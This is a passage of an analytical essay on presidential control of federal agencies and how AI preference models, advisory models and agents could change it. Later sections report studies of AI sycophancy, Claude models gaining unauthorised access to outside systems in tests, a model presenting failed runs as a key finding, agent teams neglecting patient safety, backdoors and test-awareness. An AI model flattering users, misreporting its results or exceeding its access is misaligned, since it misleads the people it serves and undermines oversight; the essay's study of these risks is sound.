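Heavy White House direction may also drive officials out. In Charles Cameron's formal model, when the White House imposes policies on officials who care about policy, moderates are the most likely to quit because they dislike putting their names to the work. Officials with extreme views may stay and wait for the next president, and those who care little and do little may stay too. After a few changes of party, the agency has lost its most useful staff. The model does not measure how often this happens, but it is a reason for presidents to worry about who leaves as well as how many.

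Bednar studied agency capacity and presidential control together. He defines capacity as the expertise, experience and teamwork that let an agency choose between options and get a rule through the required procedures. He built measures of it from more than 115 million personnel records and compared them with the outcomes of over 5,000 rules under three presidents. Agencies with more capacity were more likely to finish a rule before the president's term ended. The usual indicators of presidential control also predicted completion, but less strongly as capacity fell, and they made no meaningful difference in low-capacity agencies. The agencies with the most capacity were often the most insulated from politics.

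Agency capacity is not randomly distributed, and presidents may neglect weak agencies because they care little about what those agencies do. Bednar accounted for presidential priorities, which partly addresses that objection. His result is consistent with Kennedy's and with the OIRA study. Together, they suggest that many presidential failures occur because people who are willing to do the work don't get it done.

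### The speed of 2025

All of that research describes earlier presidents. Anyone who concluded from it that presidential control is slow and partial would have expected much less change than occurred in 2025.

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. By 10 March his Secretary of State had announced the end of 83% of programmes at the US Agency for International Development (USAID). On 1 July the State Department took over the rest, although Congress had made USAID a separate agency by statute. In March the Education Department set out to cut its staff by nearly half. A judge ordered it to take people back, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in July. Across the government, the administration offered employees several months' pay if they agreed to resign, and about 154,000 accepted. These resignations and the dismissals of board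 members and probationary staff accounted for most of the fall in the federal workforce by January 2026.

The administration did nearly all of this with memos, mass emails, and small teams that gained access to agencies' payment and personnel systems. It did not need advanced AI. The claim that practical limits keep presidents from using their authority is therefore too broad. At USAID, Trump's practical control went beyond any clear legal authority to close an agency.

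Bednar said on the podcast that some of the civil service laws the administration relied on are older than the modern civil service, and that earlier presidents could have used them in the same way. In his account, they held back because they thought they needed a working federal workforce to carry out their agendas, so some of what looked like weakness may have been restraint. Reagan shrank particular agencies, and Clinton made some of the largest staff reductions in history, but both accepted that the government had to keep functioning.

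Even so, some orders were blocked or reversed. On 27 January 2025 the White House budget office sent a memo telling agencies to pause grants and loans across the government. A judge blocked the pause the next day, and the office withdrew the memo the day after that. In February the Energy Department dismissed staff who look after nuclear weapons, then tried within days to bring most of them back. In November Congress temporarily halted staff reductions as part of the deal that ended a government shutdown.

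### Stopping and building

Most of the rapid changes in 2025 involved stopping something, and Neustadt's five conditions help to explain why. An order to stop paying is public and clear, and the few people who control the payment system have all they need to obey it. Those who doubt the president's authority to give the order must go to court, and in the meantime the money goes unpaid and the organisations that depended on it lay off staff.

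Carrying out a new policy requires many people to do their part. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this point in *Implementation* (1973), about a federal jobs programme in Oakland that had wide support but produced few jobs. Suppose a policy has to pass through twenty steps, and each has a 95% chance of going as the president wants. If the steps are independent, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time. A president who wants to halt the same policy needs only one step to fail. These figures are illustrative, and a determined White House can go back and repair a failed step, but the difference between carrying out a policy and halting it does not depend on the exact numbers.

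Repealing a rule is more like creating a policy than stopping one, because a repeal normally has to go through the same procedure as a new rule. Trump ordered a review of Obama's Clean Power Plan in March 2017, but the EPA didn't publish the repeal until July 2019. A narrow rule can go faster. In February 2018, Trump asked for a ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire like a machine gun, and the Justice Department finished the rule that December. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2024.

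The difference also affects how to read the earlier studies. Kennedy counted only final rules, so his low rates measure how often agencies produce new rules when a president tells them to, not how often they stop doing something. Wood and Waterman counted agencies' output, which can fall as well as rise, and found responses in every agency they studied.

Immigration enforcement is the main exception. In July 2025 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion, and by January 2026 the administration reported that it had hired 12,000 officers and agents, more than doubling the force. A president can evidently expand an agency quickly when it is one of his top priorities and Congress funds it. But he cannot give hundreds of programmes that much attention at once, and Congress rarely provides that much money.

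### Did the cuts weaken the president's own programme?

Where Trump wanted an agency to do less, losing its staff did not hinder him. Few of the people who left USAID, for example, would have helped him with anything he wanted from it. The harder cases are agencies he still wanted work from. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, describes the administration as working "at cross-purposes with itself", because it cut the workforce while trying to rescind a large number of rules and assert federal power in new ways.

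Bednar's results predict trouble for such a programme. Writing a repeal that survives in court takes the same lawyers and economists who know how to write a rule. Offers to pay employees to resign tend to attract those who are close to retirement or can easily find other work, and they are often experienced. If the agencies lost enough experienced staff, the president's greater legal power over those who remain would do little to get the repeals finished.

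It is too early to be sure this has happened. The rules Bednar studied date from before the cuts, and a 12% fall in total employment could leave a particular rule-writing team intact or eliminate it. The rise in OIRA's pending reviews since the start of 2025 suggests that agencies were still producing many drafts. A better measure will be how many repeals the agencies finish by January 2029 and how many of those the courts uphold. Meanwhile, the administration has turned to AI to do some of the drafting with fewer people.

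## AI models that apply the president's preferences or advise the president

OIRA concentrates on significant rules, and hardly anyone around the president sees the permits, internal instructions and benefit decisions that make up most of the government's work. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein warned that a preference model could check all of these decisions and documents against what the president would want. The Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli replied in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that a president would gain more from an advisory model, one that helps him make his own decisions.

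### How a preference model would work

The White House would train a general-purpose language model on the president's speeches, executive orders, signing statements and social media posts, adding new ones as they appeared. Rozenshtein calls the result "TrumpGPT". Agencies would use it to check whether their memos, agendas and recommendations matched what the president would probably want. The model might flag the engineers' strict draft of the truck rule as conflicting with the president's promise to cut costs for trucking firms.

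Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves policy detail has time for only twenty or thirty major issues. The model would infer his views on the rest. It could, for instance, compare a wetlands permit with his energy policy, or guidance on organic food labels with his agricultural priorities. To keep the model from drifting from his views, staff would occasionally show him a few of its decisions and use his corrections to adjust it.

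This is the last of five ways Rozenshtein thinks AI could strengthen the presidency. The other four are near-permanent emergency powers, enforcement of every law against every violator, mass personalised propaganda, and secret national security systems that act too fast for anyone to oversee.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 podcast, Jack Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein for details, and Rozenshtein described an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before putting any policy into effect. He added that most of the executive branch's work, by volume, is deciding individual cases about benefits, immigration or taxes, and that agencies could automate much of this. He said it would be easy today to build a model that scores every asylum application, and that a White House could set it to refuse everyone or to admit nearly everyone.

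The asylum example is the most practical one, but it hardly needs a model of the president's preferences, because someone can specify how strict the system should be. It is harder to establish that a model could infer what the president wants when nobody has specified it.

### Does the president have a preference to predict?

Suppose a county wants to fill two acres of marsh to build a road, and the president has never heard of the project. He may have said something general that settles the matter, such as a promise to approve all road projects quickly. He might form a view if somebody explained the flood risk. Or he might not care. The officials interviewed by Bernstein and Rodríguez suspected that the president didn't care about many of the questions they handled.

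If the president does not care, no fact about him can make the model's answer right or wrong, yet the county still gets a decision that appears to come from him. Designers could have the model flag cases where he probably has no view and leave the permit to the official. That would be more honest, but it would give up much of the control Rozenshtein has in mind. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the model would be least useful on prominent issues, where the president's staff already work hard to find out what he wants, and most useful deep in the bureaucracy. The president is least likely to have preferences about decisions made there.

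A president's broad preferences apply even to minor decisions. A president who wants fewer burdens on business wants fewer in marsh permits too, and applying that preference to thousands of permits would give him real influence. But officials usually know his broad preferences already. When they do, the model's predictions would add little, though it would help him detect officials who ignore those preferences.

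Prominent decisions are hard to predict because the president's view of them may change afterwards. Goldsmith gave the example of the US attack on 2 September 2025 on a boat that the administration said was carrying drugs. A commander ordered a second strike, and President Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein suspected that Trump would have approved the second strike at the time, provided it brought no bad publicity, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. A model could have correctly predicted his approval that day, but the prediction would no longer have matched his stated view when reporters asked about the strike.

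### Who writes the instructions?

Presidents also have conflicting preferences. A president who has promised both cheap energy and clean water has given the model conflicting guidance on the marsh permit. Rozenshtein suggests giving more weight to recent statements, which helps when a president has changed his mind but not when he still wants both things. Someone must decide which promise counts for more, and may also have to decide whether a joke at a rally counts at all and whether a late-night post outranks a signed order.

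People other than the president write much of the training material. Speechwriters write speeches, and agencies often help draft executive orders. A model trained on these texts would partly learn what the staff wanted.

White House offices already compete to speak for the president, as EPA appointees told Bressman and Vandenbergh in interviews. If one office controlled the model's instructions, it could write its own position into them, and every agency would receive that position as the president's. An official who gets a phone call from a White House aide can ask whether the president knows about it, but she couldn't usefully ask that about a model that supposedly speaks for him on everything. A preference model could therefore give White House staff much more control over agencies without giving the president more control over the staff, and unitary executive theory justifies only the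 president's control.

Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president would instead have some models trained on the views of a defence secretary he trusts, or of a lower-ranking official with more expertise. Rozenshtein agreed that this could strengthen presidential control. But it is a form of delegation, and the president would again depend on how closely the secretary's views matched his own.

### How well can a model predict one person?

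In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested whether a language model can answer questions as a particular person would. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, background, reasoning and economic choices. The people and their "digital twins" then answered the same new questions in 19 studies with 1,784 participants in total. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular news article.

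The accuracy score is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
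| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The gap in accuracy between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The full set of answers improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. The demographic facts included party and political ideology, so the second row approximates the guess of an official who knows the president's party and general outlook. A preference model is worth having only if it does clearly better than that guess.

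Earlier results looked better. Peng and colleagues describe one study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook it. A second study reported 88% on a similar measure, but it did not test how well a model would do with demographic facts alone. Both studies used well-known questions that may have been in the models' training data.

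Later research also gives reasons for caution. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used people's writing to predict their answers to personality questionnaires. In many of its tests, the models gave roughly the answers an average person would, which keeps the typical error low but reveals little about the individual. That would be a serious fault in a model of a president, who is unlikely to be average. In a large set of psychology experiments described in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of that person's choices.

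How a model is trained seems to matter, though. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), training a model on what people have actually done can improve predictions of what they do next. The White House could train a model on the decision memos that presidents have approved or rejected. These are probably a better guide than speeches, which are meant to persuade.

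None of these studies involved a president. A president leaves far more text than a survey volunteer, and the newest models are more capable than some of those tested, so a good preference model might do well on subjects close to ones the president has already decided. The evidence gives much less reason to trust it on subjects further from those decisions, such as the marsh.

### When the model beats the official

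The delegation formula, in which bias b and typical error e give the president an average loss of b² + e², also applies to software. The software's bias might come from the developer's choices or from the aide who wrote the instructions.

| Who decides the truck rule | Bias | Error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president, without expert advice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The department's engineers | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
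| An accurate preference model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| A less accurate preference model | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The accurate model easily outperforms the engineers, but the less accurate one does worse than they do, even though both models have the same small bias. With a bias of 0.1, the model is no longer worth using once its error exceeds about 0.39. These numbers are also illustrative.

The error has to include mistakes about facts as well as preferences. A model may predict exactly how the president weighs cost against safety and still select the wrong rule, because his speeches contain nothing about how often brakes fail. Those facts would have to come from the engineers, who could write their memo to favour the strict rule. They could also run drafts through the model until they found wording that passed. Goldsmith worried that agencies would stop deliberating once they had an oracle,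 and would lose the new facts that come up when departments argue. Losing those facts would make e larger in the formula.

The result also depends on how strongly the official disagrees with the president, who gains most when the disagreement is large. An expert appointee with a bias of only 0.2 causes the president a loss of 0.04, so replacing her judgement with even the accurate model would make him slightly worse off. Research on career staff suggests that deliberate resistance explains only a modest part of presidents' failures, so the gains may be smaller than a president who distrusts the bureaucracy would expect.

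Rozenshtein's best defence is that the model only has to be better than the people who now make these decisions. The first three rows of the table show how that could happen. He also told Goldsmith that giving a president even 10% more power would be a very important change. That claim is much easier to defend than a claim of complete control, and it could be true of a model that worked in only a few agencies. Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build anything more within three to five years, and Rozenshtein largely agreed.

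### What a president can learn from a sample

Rozenshtein proposes to address errors by having the president check a sample of decisions. Suppose agencies make a million decisions with the model in a year, and staff pick 200 at random for him to review. At five minutes each, the review takes him almost 17 hours, and he finds no mistakes.

If a share p of all the decisions were wrong, the chance of picking 200 correct ones would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The president can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the million decisions, or 15,000, are wrong. To lower that limit to 1,000, he would have to check about 3,000 decisions and find no mistakes, which would take 250 hours.

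The true number of mistakes could be far below 15,000. No president reviews a random sample of officials' decisions today, so even this upper limit would give him more information than he has now. But the limit holds only if he recognises every mistake he sees. If he notices only half, as a busy person reading short summaries late in the day easily could, the limit doubles to about 3%, or 30,000 decisions.

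Random samples are also likely to miss rare disasters. If ten of the million decisions were disastrous, the 200 would have about a one in 500 chance of including any of them. Staff could include more of the important cases, but then the president would rely on staff to know which cases were important.

A single model is also likely to repeat the same mistake across many decisions. If it misread one line of a president's speech, it might deny the same kind of permit in every state. Thousands of officials misunderstand a president in different ways, and some of their errors cancel out. A repeated mistake does more damage, but it is easier to correct once someone finds it.

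The president may have no view on the marsh permit until he reads the summary, and his answer will then depend partly on whether the summary mentions the flood risk. If staff use that answer to correct the model, they train it on what he approves after reading their summaries, which may differ from what he would choose if he knew more.

### A model that advises the president

DiNapoli thinks a bigger change will come from moving information up to the president than from spreading the president's preferences down. He imagines President Kennedy hearing his advisers' recommendations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and then asking an AI system to assess the options. DiNapoli considers such a system inevitable because company executives and federal employees already use AI, and a president who did not would fall behind his own subordinates. The pressure to keep up is real, but "inevitable"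 is too strong because a president may prefer to talk to people.

Security risks rule out a public chatbot for this work, so DiNapoli proposes a hub with spokes. The hub is what the president sees on the screen. Each spoke is a separate AI agent with access to its own classified or unclassified data. Developers could divide the agents by department, such as State, Defense and the Treasury, or by task, such as briefings, legal analysis and finding weaknesses in a plan.

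DiNapoli prefers several agents to one for two reasons. If the briefing agent invents a fact about an enemy, the error need not spread to the other agents as long as each keeps its own data. Investigators can also tell more easily which agent did what. But keeping data separate only partly contains the error, because the hub may still pass the invented fact to the president, and an agent that never sees the briefing cannot correct it. The design works better if some agents are assigned to check the others' claims against separate sources.

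For the truck rule, the Transportation agent would read crash records and inspection reports and estimate how often brakes fail. In the delegation model, better information like this can make it worthwhile for the president to overrule the engineers. Nobody has to predict the president's preferences, because he can state them himself.

A president advised by a model still has to spend time on each decision. The model could help him decide his twenty or thirty major issues better, and perhaps a few more, but he could not use it to decide a million permits. It might have a wider effect by showing him what agencies are doing. Goldsmith doubted much of the argument for preference models, but had no doubt that AI would let the White House extract and analyse more information from the executive branch. A president who can see which office has delayed his rule for six months can make better use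 of his power to dismiss its head. Preference models and advisory models both leave most of the work to officials, though O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect that AI will eventually replace those officials.

### Would it tell him he was wrong?

DiNapoli warns that an advisory model could create an "echo chamber" around the president. Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Users rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the models more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical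 questions in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

This problem may be worse when the subject is politics. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who discussed politics with a sycophantic model became more extreme in their views and more certain of them.

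The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which measured the choices people made after taking a model's advice. The ordinary version of the model used sycophantic language, but on average its advice brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where a right answer existed. A more flattering version did less to bring choices together. So a somewhat sycophantic adviser can still be useful, at least on the kinds of decisions the experiment covered. However, the study notes that flattery may do more harm on matters tied to a person's identity, and many presidential decisions are of that kind.

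In the delegation model, the president's risk depends on how far the advisory model's estimate leans toward what he already believed. Suppose the estimate is a weighted average of the truth and his belief, with weight w on his belief, and he takes it at face value. If his original error was 0.5, his average loss from deciding the truck rule himself is 0.25w², compared with 0.16 if he leaves it to the engineers. With w at 0.4, his loss is 0.04, so he does better to overrule them. At 0.8, the two losses are equal. Above that, he would do better to leave the rule to the engineers, but an estimate close to his own belief has made him more confident in overruling them.

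Human advisers flatter presidents too, and they have careers to protect. But a president usually has several advisers who disagree, and some will resign over a bad decision. An AI agent assigned to argue against each plan might supply some of that disagreement, unless the president has it switched off. The president's approval is a poor training signal for any of these agents, because people tend to reward agreement.

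### Decisions the president must make himself

Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says a president need not obey. Constitutional limits are harder to avoid. The Supreme Court recognised in *McElrath v. United States* that the president must perform some acts personally, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill.

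The Justice Department's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) advised that once a president has decided to approve a bill, a subordinate may add the president's signature, for instance with an autopen, a machine that reproduces it. By the same reasoning, a preference model's prediction that the president would like a bill could not count as approval, because the president would not have made the decision.

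That rule does not apply to the truck rule or the marsh permit, because Congress gives those decisions to officials. An official can consult a model that predicts the president's preferences and then sign. Peter Strauss, who thinks such decisions legally belong to the official, would object if she treated the prediction as an order. A supporter of unitary executive theory might also object, because the president has not given an order.

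DiNapoli worries that a president could come to defer to an advisory model so completely that he gave up his own judgement. He cites a survey by SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of what AI told them, and another 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells business software, so it may have an interest in these results, and executives may not do what they say in a survey. But a president might well defer to AI in the way these executives describe.

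A court would struggle to stop a president from approving an AI system's recommendations without much thought. Presidents have always signed things on their advisers' word, and no judge can measure how hard a president thought before agreeing. If the system acted on its own unless the president objected, a court could more easily find that he hadn't made the decision, because his silence would be weak evidence that he had.

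DiNapoli also asks whether AI agents that replaced cabinet members would count as "Officers of the United States". A system that only gives advice has none of the legal authority that makes someone an officer. If it took over the Secretary of Transportation's power to issue rules, the first problem would be that the statute gives that power to the Secretary. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also limits what data the government may collect about Americans to train or run the model.

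### Who keeps the prompts?

An advisory model would produce a detailed record of the president's questions and its answers. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes records of a president's official work public property and requires him to document his deliberations and decisions. DiNapoli thinks that some of the model's training data, prompts and answers could fall under the Act, and that Congress could make funding for the model depend on keeping them. A president would probably claim executive privilege, the right to keep some internal discussions confidential. The Act preserves such claims, and even without one, it gives the public no access until at least five years after he leaves office.

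On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department advised the president that he need not obey the Presidential Records Act. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), concludes that Congress had no power to pass the Act and that the Act intrudes on the president's independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) gives two good replies. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a similar law about Richard Nixon's papers and said that Congress could regulate presidential records. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for federal property, a power the department's opinion did not discuss. The department argues that the 1977 decision was wrong, but only the Supreme Court can overrule it.

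On 20 May, Judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to comply with it (CBS News, *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*). His order does not cover the president or vice president, but Bates said staff must still keep records that the president creates and passes to them (Daily Record, 2026). If the president typed a question into an AI model himself and showed nobody the answer, the order might not protect the question or the answer. If his staff ran the model and held its logs, they would probably have to keep both.

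The government appealed. At argument on 16 October, the D.C. Circuit judges searched for any limit on the president's authority over his own work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, also reports that the judges pressed the government hard. If the government wins, a president could delete the logs, which may be the only evidence of whether he made a decision himself or accepted the model's proposal.

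## AI agents doing the work of officials

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if AI agents took over the work of officials, a president could command a "swarm of loyal robotic bureaucrats" and have things done that officials might now refuse to do. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute those who obey an illegal order, and some officials will refuse an order they think is wrong. Agents would have none of these reasons to refuse unless the law required developers to build some in.

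A rough calculation shows how AI agents could make unlawful orders easier to carry out long before they replace every official. Suppose an order needs ten people, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 35% of the time. If agents that never refuse do eight of the ten jobs, it succeeds 81% of the time. Real refusals are often less final, since a president can replace the person who refuses, as Andrew Jackson replaced William Duane, but replacing people takes time and attracts attention.

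O'Keefe and colleagues add that agents would not leak. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Agents could also finish a task before a judge had time to stop it. A judge took only a day to block the White House's pause on grants in 2025, but even that could be too long if agents carried out the order in minutes.

O'Keefe and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about what happens if nobody prevents it, and they do not oppose AI in government. The hypothesis can come true only if AI agents are competent at officials' work and have the legal authority to do it. The agents must also obey the president rather than the company that built them, an agency head or a White House aide, and the government must keep enough people to supervise them.

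### Are agents good enough?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and analysing data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

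A score of 82% does not mean that an agency could do without 82% of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and that models may be passing the easier parts. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent that handled truck crash data this way might treat missing inspection reports as evidence that brakes rarely fail.

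Other evidence about agents' abilities is more favourable. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though he notes that most jobs involve more than that. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes agents recreating complex programs that would take people weeks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of paid freelance projects that the best agent completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

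None of these tests covers government work directly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they left government out of their November 2026 benchmark of valuable professional tasks to concentrate on the fields where they expect the best models to matter most. The closest match to benefits-office work may be the clerical work described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which includes filling out forms and updating customer records. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of general computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

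Agents look closest to replacing officials where the rules are clear and the results are easy to check. Epoch already partly automates its basic charts. Writing a repeal that survives in court is much further off, because it takes judgement about which evidence matters. But Fable's score rose from 65% for version 5.1 in Epoch's October report to 82% for version 5.2 in November, so the gap may not last through another presidential term.

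### What happens when agents work in teams

An agency would need many AI agents working together, and a team can behave worse than its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same programming tasks, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals, and the result showed which one they had put first.

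Teams of agents using Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap for the same model was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested. A government that tested only a single agent, or a team on only one job, could badly misjudge how a team would do on another job.

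Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the software. They were less likely than an agent working alone to test the whole system, to discover that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem once they had found it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change anyone's work. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

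A team of AI agents can also weaken presidential control when every agent follows its instructions, because no single agent's task covers the president's policy as a whole. For example, each section of a truck rule might follow its instructions while the whole rule costs the industry far more than the president promised. The same narrow focus would make agents a poor check on the president, because an agent that ignores harm outside its own task is unlikely to notice that it is helping with something illegal. Putting one agent in charge may keep the team's work in line with the president's policy, but the president then depends on whoever instructs that agent.

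### Whom would the agents obey?

An agent's behaviour depends partly on how its developer trained it and partly on the instructions and permissions its user sets. The president does not personally train the agent or set its instructions and permissions. As with a preference model, whoever writes the instructions, whether the Secretary's staff or a White House aide, could substitute their own wishes for the president's. With agents, they could also carry out the policy without persuading anyone else in the department.

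The vendor also has some influence, since how it trains a model affects what the model will refuse to do. O'Keefe and colleagues list government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse among the recent threats to the rule of law. Such attempts would be pointless if vendors had no power over what the president can do with their models, but they also suggest that vendors may lose that power.

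Even an agent that tries to follow orders may do things its user would never approve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards during security tests, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation. After the first three cases came to light, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of the causes. A president whose agents acted this way would have to explain the result, even though the agents were not disloyal.

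It is also hard to check what a model is disposed to do. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that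 some bad behaviour may appear only in particular contexts.

Disobeying a president is far from causing a catastrophe, but the White House would also have to look for a hidden tendency, usually with less access to the model than its developer has. METR's reassurance also weakens as agents become capable enough to replace officials. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related worry about "backdoors", hidden flaws that would make an agent misbehave under certain conditions, and a president could not assume that all of them would work in his favour.

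### Who would check the work?

Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how much checking agents may need. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done, and missed one of the four cases. The company then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. A person who spent one minute on each of those would have needed nearly 90 years of full-time work. The wider search found no other case as serious, but it relied on an AI model to read the records of AI models. Hong's results give some reason for caution, because the models in Epoch's tests preferred their own output to better human work.

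AI agents would make routine government decisions easier to supervise. Suppose agents decide a million benefit claims a year and send the hardest 2% to human reviewers, who spend 20 minutes on each. Four full-time employees could do that, whereas checking every claim would take about 190. Four would be enough only if the agents send the right claims, and somebody has to check a sample of the rest to see whether they do.

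Those few employees would need to know the benefit rules very well, and people mostly learn such rules by deciding claims. An agency that gave all its junior work to agents could save money for years and then have nobody to promote. Bednar's finding that presidents get less from agencies with little expertise could then apply to that agency, even if its software were capable.

### Can software hold an office?

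An officer of the United States exercises "significant authority" and holds a continuing position established by law. An AI agent that granted licences might seem to meet the first requirement. But the Constitution also requires officers to take an oath and makes them liable to impeachment, which implies that an officer is someone who can make a promise and be punished for breaking it. The civil service statute defines an officer as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that the same word in the Patent Act means a human being, so an AI system cannot be an inventor. A court would very probably hold that an AI system cannot be an officer either.

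An AI agent can do an officer's work without holding the office. The Secretary of Transportation could sign a truck rule that agents had researched, drafted and defended against public comments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute about fees at stockyards, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary of Agriculture had to consider the evidence himself, although assistants could sift it for him. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not probe how he had made up his mind. An official who approves 500 of an agent's decisions in one morning may be violating the requirement to consider the evidence, but the 1941 ruling makes that hard to prove.

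It is less clear whether the official could let the agent make the final decision. The D.C. Circuit held in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004) that officials may normally delegate decisions to their subordinates but need Congress's permission to delegate them to outsiders. Software does not clearly belong to either group. The government would probably argue that the software is a tool and that the official made the decision by choosing how to set it up. That argument is plausible when the software checks whether a form is complete, but weak when it decides whether a refugee is telling the truth. Sometimes the statute answers the question. Immigration law, for example, defines an immigration judge as "an attorney" whom the Attorney General appoints.

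### Removal without fear

Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning in *Slaughter* depends on officials knowing that the president can dismiss them, but software cannot fear dismissal. A president can have an agent's instructions rewritten or the agent switched off, and a correction can reach every copy at once, whereas firing one inspector changes how the others behave only if they take note. However, the president has to discover the problem first. An official who fears for her job tries to guess what the president would want in a situation nobody foresaw, while an agent will do that only if its training or instructions lead it to.

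If AI agents do the work of officials, control depends less on the power to remove and more on the power to instruct. *Slaughter* did not settle who has the power to instruct. Stack and Strauss would let the Secretary decide what the agents drafting the truck rule should aim for, while a unitary executive theorist would let the president decide. Harrison's version of the theory applies more easily to software than a version that depends on dismissal.

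AI agents could also give a president a way around the civil service cases. *Perkins* and the 1978 Act protect employees, and an agent is not an employee. An administration that lost the immigration judges' case could still assign other protected employees' work to agents and lay those employees off under the separate rules for reorganisations, unless Congress had required their positions.

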